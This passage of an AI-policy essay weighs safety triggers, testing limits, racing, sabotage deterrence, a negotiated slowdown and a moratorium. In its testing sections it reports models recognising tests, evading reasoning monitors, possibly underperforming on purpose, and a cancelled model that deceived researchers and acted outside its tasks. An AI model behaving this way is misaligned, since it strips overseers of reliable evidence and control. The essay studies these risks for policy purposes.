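The response takes 12 months, so it comes too late if progress is more than 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, and at that pace the danger would arrive in about nine and a half months, two and a half months before the response. METR's figure for models from all developers was 1.4 times, which would leave less than a month to spare.

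AI might also speed up the response. If it halved the time needed for testing and for building safeguards, but not the time needed to decide, the response would take seven and a half months. That would be fast enough at 1.9 times the old pace but not at three times.

The example assumes that ability rises smoothly, but it rises in steps as developers make new models. A model 20 months of progress ahead of the previous one could pass the warning test and reach the dangerous level at the same time. There would then be no time to respond unless the developer kept the model locked away during testing.

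Agreeing on the response in advance can remove most of the time needed to decide. In the rapid case, that would still leave nine months of work and only six months to do it. A legislature that started drafting a law only after the warning would finish even later.

### Tests that miss an ability

The timing condition also assumes that the test detects the ability when it appears. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a model may seem to lack an ability because testers prompted it badly, gave it too few tools or didn't fine-tune it. The software developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which let it reuse earlier reasoning. The higher score cost less ($19,000 versus $26,000), so testers couldn't have found the difference just by spending more.

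Testing with too little inference can also hide an ability. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a well-defended network each time it tries. Testers who run it ten times have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who runs it 200 times has a 98% chance. These figures assume the attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker after the first few. If running costs then fall tenfold, an attacker can afford ten times as many attempts with a model that passed its safety tests a year earlier.

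Testers are less likely to underestimate a model's abilities if they use as much inference compute as a serious attacker could afford, including at next year's prices. They can also overestimate its abilities if it has memorised questions similar to those in the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) describes an early example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it.

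OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores on most alignment tests mean developers are losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading. Mowshowitz also worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed on biology tests, where some scores fell slightly. A small fall is weak evidence of this, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

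A safety test can become much less informative if models recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test fails it 90% of the time. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. If they recognise it 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, a pass reduces the chance only to about 17%. The test then provides little evidence of safety, even though models keep passing it.

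OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem. In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it wrote that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Danger before release

Many safety rules apply when a company releases a model, but some dangers start earlier. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, the model could escape its developer's control, or the developer could use it to build a more capable one. Rapid self-improvement makes all of these more serious.

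GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had already used it internally, so a safeguard that applied only at release would have come too late to address any danger from that use. OpenAI says it has also strengthened its internal security and safety measures.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI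 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI gave up a valuable product when its tests went badly, which is good evidence that voluntary rules can have some force. But the model already existed by the time the tests found the problem. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so a less careful company could have seen the same evidence and gone ahead. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the model's successor.

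Anthropic has begun to set rules for the period before release. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security for the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The 14-day wait may be long enough to run tests and stop if they go badly, but probably not to build a new safeguard.

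### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of trigger in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next fragments of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99, or a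 perplexity of roughly 2.7. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of roughly 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies wouldn't cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

Pre-training loss has advantages as a warning sign. Developers can measure it long before release, when a model is probably less able to manipulate the result than it would be once finished. Loss is also continuous, so a company can see a limit approaching.

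Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Developers can change a model's loss by adjusting how they train or test it. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

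*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists figures from Kaplan's reply for four OpenAI models, which show how much a model's loss can fail to capture. The last column is Anthropic's own index of ability.

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, since they also miss what a model gains after pre-training.

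Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.8 at Anthropic. A shared limit would need a shared test, or outside evaluators who can check each company's results. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies, while neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Anthropic plans to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

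Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if companies can raise a limit whenever they judge themselves ready, but too dismissive if their safeguards have to meet a fixed standard first.

### How much evidence to demand

Choosing a trigger means choosing how much evidence justifies action. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argue that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks. They want researchers and governments to plan which policy responses would follow from which conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, rather than simply wait. An article in the AI newsletter Transformer notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. The case for basing policy on evidence is that rules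 based on guesses may burden useful products, miss the real danger and be hard to repeal.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is essential but argue that requiring a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are hard to study. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They think AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring independent risk assessments. This seems a strong point, since AI companies control much of the evidence regulators would need.

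The evidence on loss of control shows how difficult the choice can be. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

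Both sides can find support in the review. No study was strong enough to justify a firmer judgement that a dangerous property was present, and the two studies of autonomous replication conflicted. The evidence on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against models having it. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

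Uuk and colleagues say that weak plausibility does not justify inaction, because loss of control might be irreversible while the evidence can improve. They also warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking unacceptable risks. For instance, no responsible team would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could spread and survive there. A rule that required such proof would take effect only after the harm had happened.

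The two sides therefore have more in common than their titles suggest. Both want better evidence and responses planned in advance. They still disagree about what a company should do while the evidence is unclear. Because the evidence will often be unclear, that decision may matter more than the exact threshold.

### Earlier triggers and safer defaults

One remedy is to trigger the safeguard earlier. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer, making the safeguard mandatory when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near rather than when it is clearly present. In the worked example, if the response takes 12 months and progress is three times as fast as before, the warning must come 36 months ahead of the danger, measured at the old pace. That is twice as far ahead as before.

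Earlier triggers cause more false alarms. Mengesha warns that these damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. A company can limit the damage from false alarms by using graduated responses. Its rule might require only more testing and preparation after an early sign, and a halt after a stronger one.

Preparing safeguards in advance also helps. If the company in the example had already agreed on its response and prepared most of the safeguards, it might need two months to detect the ability and two to act. It would then be ready two months early, even in the rapid case.

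If the safeguards aren't ready, the company can stop first and build them afterwards. Stopping might take days instead of seven months, so a company that needed two months to detect the danger could still stop in time. But stopping only holds back that company's models, so if an equally advanced rival keeps going, the danger may still arrive after six months.

A rule's default matters most when tests give no clear answer. METR found that much of the unpublished evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even though it had unusually good access. In such a case, a company could continue under a rule that required proof of danger, but would have to stop or add protection under one that required evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something like the latter in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards when their tests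 couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A default of stopping would also give companies a reason to develop better tests, because unclear results would cost them money.

That default should be strictest for open-weight releases if safeguards are removable, because a warning can't help once the weights are public. Testing has to happen before release, with a larger safety margin to allow for later fine-tuning and cheaper inference.

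A company can still change its rules when they become inconvenient. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if it was rated "high" or below with its safeguards counted. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it anyway. Reaching this level once seemed to require a halt, but now it requires more safeguards. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its earlier promise, because the old rating took safeguards into account and the company has since revised its framework.

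*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that someone writing a commitment in 2020 would have demanded a pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that models have now done such things or come close. Developers can answer that some early warning signs turned out to be less dangerous than people expected. That is a reasonable argument for changing a threshold, but a company under commercial pressure would also make it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them, so the protection the framework provides depends partly on Anthropic's least careful competitor.

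A law could stop a company from relaxing a trigger on its own, and could apply the same trigger to its domestic rivals. It could require the company to publish its reasons for any change and get an outside body's approval before the change takes effect. But the legislature would have to pass the law before the warning signs appeared, and let the regulator make the tests stricter as models improve.

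## Do racing, deterrence and a negotiated slowdown survive the wrong answer?

A law can bind a country's own AI developers but not a rival's. Governments can deal with a rival in four broad ways: get ahead of it, threaten to sabotage it, agree with it to slow down, or agree with it to stop. Each relies on guesses about the technology, and how well each would hold up if those guesses were wrong is again a matter of judgement.

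### Racing

In July 2025 the US government published a national AI plan called *Winning the Race*. People who favour racing argue that a country learns to make AI safe by building it, selling it and fixing what goes wrong. They also think that falling behind a hostile rival would be more dangerous than moving too fast.

A small lead might become permanent if AI improves itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

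NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that governments can't count and cap AI as they did missiles, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its industrial inputs. It adds that China is behind in both models and hardware, so China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

Specialists disagree about how a race would affect peace. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of short contributions, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could aid stability, and Miles Brundage argues against it.

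If self-improvement is gradual, there may be no point at which one country wins the race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the contest to a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. A country that built a new model eight months before its rival but took two years longer to put it to use in factories and hospitals would get the benefits 16 months after the rival did. A lead is worth even less if models are cheap to run and easy to steal or copy. In these cases, racing wastes money and sacrifices some safety, but the country can still change course.

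Rapid self-improvement makes a lead more valuable and much harder to use safely. Suppose a country is eight months ahead and wants to spend six months checking a model before letting it design its successor. At today's pace, it finishes the checks with two months of its lead left. If its rival's progress becomes three times as fast, the rival catches up in less than three months, before the checks are half done. The leader can stay ahead only by skipping most of them. Relying on use to reveal flaws also fails, because a flawed model may have trained several successors by the time customers notice.

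Supporters of racing can reply that one country's caution doesn't make its rival cautious, and that a rival's runaway AI would be just as dangerous as its own. This is a good argument if nobody can check what the rival is doing. But both countries can make it, and in Tan's racing model both then race even when each expects to end up worse off. The argument for racing therefore depends on showing that no agreement could work.

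Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their models.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a strategy on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival that builds superintelligence could use it to develop weapons that overpower everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. A major power would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a country that expects this has less reason to start.

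The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to attacks that destroy data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other what would provoke them, begin with milder steps and leave their data centres exposed. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. Under MAIM, a country acts before the danger arrives, rather than retaliating after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

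Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets today. Their data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. Most leading companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

RAND researchers doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) set out their objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or be sure enough of the other's progress to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence quickly could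 also block the attack meant to stop it. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with growing suspicion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from building superintelligence at all. They argue that spies will watch foreign AI projects and prepare cyberattacks on them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps would make this less chaotic. Their argument is plausible for spying and minor sabotage, but less so for public threats to bomb data centres, because a government that has made such threats may feel it has to carry them out.

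The two sides also disagree about where to draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at fully autonomous AI research, in which a very large number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. But everyone would notice a national power cut, whereas AI takes over research gradually and out of sight. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, grew over several months, with no single day that would have stood out to a foreign spy.

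AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals will find it harder to observe each other than MAIM assumes. Even fairly good spying could lead a government to attack by mistake. To use invented figures, suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has begun fully autonomous research. Its spies report such research 80% of the time when it is happening and 20% of the time when it isn't. After a report, the chance is still only 31%, so the rival probably hasn't begun, and an attack would probably be a mistake. If inspections cut the false reports to 2%, the chance after a report would be 82%. The versions of MAIM that include inspections are therefore much safer than those that rely on spying.

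Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a determined rival no reason to stop. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or someone sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival continues, because the rival has to spend heavily on protection, may choose less risky methods, and reveals its intentions if it ignores repeated warnings.

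### If projects move fast or spread out

Sabotage takes time to order and carry out. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that autonomous research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years. If it is only weeks, they would set the line that triggers sabotage at an earlier stage of research, which would cause more false alarms.

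Deterrence also gets weaker as computing spreads out. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions about the slowdown proposal described below, estimates that cutting a project's computing power to a tenth makes rapid self-improvement about six times slower (80% confidence interval: 3.5 to 8 times). By this rule, attacks that destroyed 80% of a project's chips would make it about 3.5 times slower, usefully delaying superintelligence from six months away to 21. But if better software let the project do the same work with a fifth of the chips, the attacks would cause almost no delay.

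MAIM therefore works best if the most capable AI needs a few enormous sites and improves over many months. If progress is gradual, its threats may be unnecessary, and a misunderstanding could still start a war. If progress takes weeks or needs little hardware, the threats probably won't prevent anything.

Mazarr's alternative starts from the opposite guess, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no country can suddenly dominate the rest. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level, watch for danger and make their societies harder to damage. They would also hide, disperse and protect their data centres.

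Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". It would be much calmer than MAIM if progress were gradual, but if progress were rapid, the two countries would have hidden their data centres shortly before they most needed to see and stop each other. A country can't easily follow both strategies, since MAIM depends on data centres staying visible and exposed. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden shift in power might act dangerously even if they are mistaken, but finds little sign that either government thinks this way yet.

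### When is cooperation stable?

In a RAND paper, Root finds that sabotage can be the natural result of rivalry between the United States and China. The paper starts with a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, in which economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but each sabotages the other. The table shows how this can happen, with invented payoffs for one of two identical countries.

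| This country's choice | If the rival cooperates | If the rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 2 |
| Sabotage | 12 | 5 |

Sabotage pays better whatever the rival does, so both countries choose it and get 5 each, when they could have had 10.

Root then adds the possibilities that AI breakthroughs produce "wonder weapons", that the countries interact over many rounds, and that either strikes first. Each of these increases the incentive to compete. The result for many rounds is a little surprising, because repetition can help people cooperate, and did so under some conditions in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues.

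Danger that builds up over time, from misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous technology, can change the outcome in Root's model. For example, a 2% chance of catastrophe each year becomes a 33% chance over 20 years. Suppose rivalry adds an expected loss of 3 for both countries whenever either chooses sabotage. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 from cooperating. But if the rival is already sabotaging, sabotage is worth 2 and cooperating −1. Each country therefore still has to expect restraint from the other for cooperating to be the better choice, as Abraham and colleagues also found.

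### Plan A: a slowdown that each side can check

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes in detail how two countries that don't trust each other might cooperate. AI Futures Project wrote it as a year-by-year story and calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group expects the present race to end in human extinction or in a tiny number of people controlling the only superintelligent AI. It argues that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, so it tested its own proposal by writing such a story.

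In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, describes the main steps:

1. Chip factories sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the sales.
2. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
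3. They move these chips to data centres that the other country can inspect.
4. Companies go on training better models below a shared limit on ability, which both countries raise together. They have to publish their research.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

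Each country also gains the power to destroy the other's computing. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could attack them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one country breaks the deal, the other withholds permission and bombs its data centres.

China might agree to this because it is losing the race, so a guaranteed tie would be an improvement. The inspections wouldn't cost much. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, put the initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

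The plan doesn't seek a longer delay to superintelligence, because agreements between rivals tend to break down. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after Russia and the United States had fallen out over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates a 35% to 40% chance that such a slowdown deal would collapse or be badly weakened within five years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the total would reach about 60% after ten years, when the deal in the story would still be needed. Lifland hopes better AI would reduce the risk by helping to stabilise the deal.

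### Could a small hidden project win?

A government could sign the deal and keep some chips hidden. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by AI Futures Project's calculations, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. AI Futures Project puts the chance of a hidden project both staying secret and moving fast enough at below 10% in this scenario.

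Better software could make hidden projects much faster. Suppose an open project could reach superintelligence in one year, and a hidden one has a hundredth as many chips. The table applies Larsen's rule and assumes that making software ten times as efficient is as good as having ten times the chips.

| Improvement in software | Time needed at 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | At 6 times | At 8 times |
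|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 10 times | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 100 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

With today's software, even the lowest estimate gives inspectors 12 years to find the project. A hundredfold improvement in software removes that protection completely. The plan increases this risk by making other companies publish research that the hidden project can read. To counter this, AI would improve mainly by adding chips, which are hard to hide, while regulators hold back dangerous methods. Publication should also make companies less keen to pay for research that their competitors can copy.

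This might work for many years, but not if someone finds a far more efficient way to train AI. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such agreements become impossible once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous system. The blog's later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, argues that ordinary chips are currently a poor substitute for AI chips because combining hundreds of them causes delays and memory problems.

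Larsen admits that the group behind Plan A had different intuitions about hidden projects and is still very uncertain. A reader of the group's blog argues that a hidden project may be worth trying even if it is likely to fail, because the deal slows the United States down in the meantime. A country that thinks this way has less reason to comply with the deal.

### If the slowdown breaks down

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make a later disaster worse, because the world keeps building chips while the deal holds back software. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement five times as fast, a process that would have taken a year takes about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that fears this has a strong reason to break the deal before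 anyone else does.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If racing would almost certainly have ended in catastrophe, the deal could hardly make things worse. But suppose self-improvement was going to be gradual because researchers didn't have enough chips, and the risk of extinction was only 10%. Plan A would then remove the shortage that was keeping the world fairly safe. If the deal held, the world would have gone through a slowdown it might not have needed. If it broke, it could have made possible the intelligence explosion it was meant to prevent.

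The threat to destroy computing power is meant to stop either side from breaking the deal, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China could bomb the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. In 2040, before any attack, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Afterwards, both would be left mainly with older chips in storage. The United States would have ten times as many of those, so enforcing the deal would reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth.

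The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could soon rebuild. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems launch the attacks without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could be ruinous.

Davidson, who is otherwise sympathetic to Plan A, leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a country can build more chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy those it already has. The drawback is that better software can leak to hidden projects, and governments can't take it back. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether leaks or a sudden breakdown of the deal is the bigger danger. Larsen wants researchers to work out the version with fewer chips in detail, and thinks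 it might be easier to enforce.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats other countries as convenient sites. Canada and Mongolia have their own interests, as do Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply. Each could demand money, exemptions or security guarantees. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a more gradual route, in which the threat of sabotage pushes rivals to accept inspections, which then make an agreement possible. That avoids negotiating everything at once, but the world would have to get through a tense period first.

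### A moratorium

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, wants the United States and China to lead an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until it can be developed safely. People could go on using existing AI. MIRI thinks superintelligence built in the near future would lead to human extinction by default, because nobody knows how to give such a system aims compatible with human interests.

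The agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU imposes extra duties. Countries would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are among the leading AI chips of recent years. Inspectors would check registered data centres for compliance and search for hidden ones. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including some work on more efficient software.

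A halt is much simpler than Plan A. Regulators don't have to keep judging which new models are safe enough, and the world doesn't build up a large stock of chips that would become dangerous if the agreement failed. Governments have long kept to a similar rule on human cloning. Supporters can add that a government can lift a halt later, while it may be impossible to undo superintelligence.

MIRI thinks racing would be worse than the agreement, but acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities, harming industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. The agreement could also expose secrets to inspectors and make some kinds of authoritarian abuse easier.

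If the danger proves distant, a halt could mean losing many lives that better AI would have saved. Suppose better AI would save 200,000 lives a year through new medicines (an invented figure). A 20-year halt would then lose 4 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.05 percentage points. People who think the risk is large can therefore justify a halt even if it would lose millions of lives.

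But the calculation assumes the halt is in force when the danger comes. If superintelligence is 30 years away and the agreement collapses after ten, the world has lost 2 million lives and may have prevented nothing. Voters who had lived through one unnecessary halt might also refuse a second. A shorter halt with a fixed review date would limit this loss, though companies would probably spend the time preparing to race when it ended.

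Lifland prefers Plan A partly because agreements break down. If a deal lasted only three years, Plan A would have produced much more safety research than a halt, because researchers would have had better AI to use. Lifland also guesses, without much confidence, that a halt is more likely to collapse. Someone who doubts that AI can do good safety research, or that governments can tell safe models from dangerous ones, has good reason to prefer the halt. Either agreement has to include inspections, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt if they can't detect and stop cheating, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

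A moratorium would also be weaker if AI developers needed only cheap hardware. Astral Codex Ten gives the price of an H100 as $40,000, so a group of 16 costs $640,000. If software became 100 times as efficient, those 16 chips could do what $64 million worth of chips do today, while staying below the size that countries have to register. Governments could lower the limit, but they would soon be inspecting ordinary businesses and universities.

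MIRI's ban on research is meant to stop software from getting that far. It might slow progress considerably, because most researchers obey the law and large projects are hard to hide. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so to enforce the ban strictly, governments would have to monitor what researchers write and say to each other. The controls would probably get harsher as the hardware needed for a dangerous system got cheaper.

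## Which measures help whatever the answer, and are they enough?

A government that commits to a race, a threat or a treaty is betting on how AI will develop. Other measures depend much less on predicting this correctly. Officials who understand AI are useful whether models turn out to be cheap or expensive to run, and a hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whoever carried it out.

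Policy papers often call these "no-regret" steps. Mazarr and Agachi, for example, end their comparison of strategies with several that could serve as the foundations of a national strategy. The name is slightly overstated, because these steps can still waste money. Suppose a country spends $200 million on a testing agency and AI progress stalls next year. In hindsight, the best policy would have been to spend nothing, so the regret is $200 million. That is still a small loss compared with what an unprepared country might suffer if progress continues.

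### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their strategy radical optionality. A government following it would avoid heavy regulation for now, but build up its ability to regulate well if the need became clear. The case for it has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years developers will build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
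2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The conclusion depends most on the fourth assumption, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month could safely wait.

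The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend so much on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for when the stakes are so high. Taken literally, this would justify almost any programme. Governments are short of experts as well as money. Private pay can be many times a government salary, so two new offices might compete for the same few people.

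Many of the measures give officials better information. Transparency laws, such as those in California and New York, require developers to publish their safety plans so that academics and campaigners can examine them. Reporting duties require developers to send more sensitive details to a government office. This can take very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They would then add independent audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

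Employees may know about dangers that never appear in a company's reports. California's SB 53 protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. Broader state law protects most other employees only when they report a violation of the law, and a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock point out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. They support a bill in Congress that would protect anyone who tells a federal agency about a substantial and specific danger.

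Governments can also share what they learn. Britain's AI Security Institute gives its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the results of its tests on unreleased models, and the two sometimes test models together. Britain's institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding. Winter and Bullock want CAISI to have more money, a permanent legal basis, and a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also favour better security for model weights, which lets a developer delay a dangerous release, and legal definitions that can be updated.

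Finally, they warn against laws that close off options. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Congress would probably not have replaced those laws soon, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

### Keeping several strategies possible

RAND's Freedom of Action strategy, published in September 2026, applies similar reasoning to national security. As Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it, the United States should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows which strategy is best. RAND considers seven:

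| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress rival programmes |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, sharing computing power and control |
| Preparedness | Rely on informal coordination, such as voluntary commitments and incident reports, and prepare to recover from accidents |
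| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set limits, with checks on compliance |
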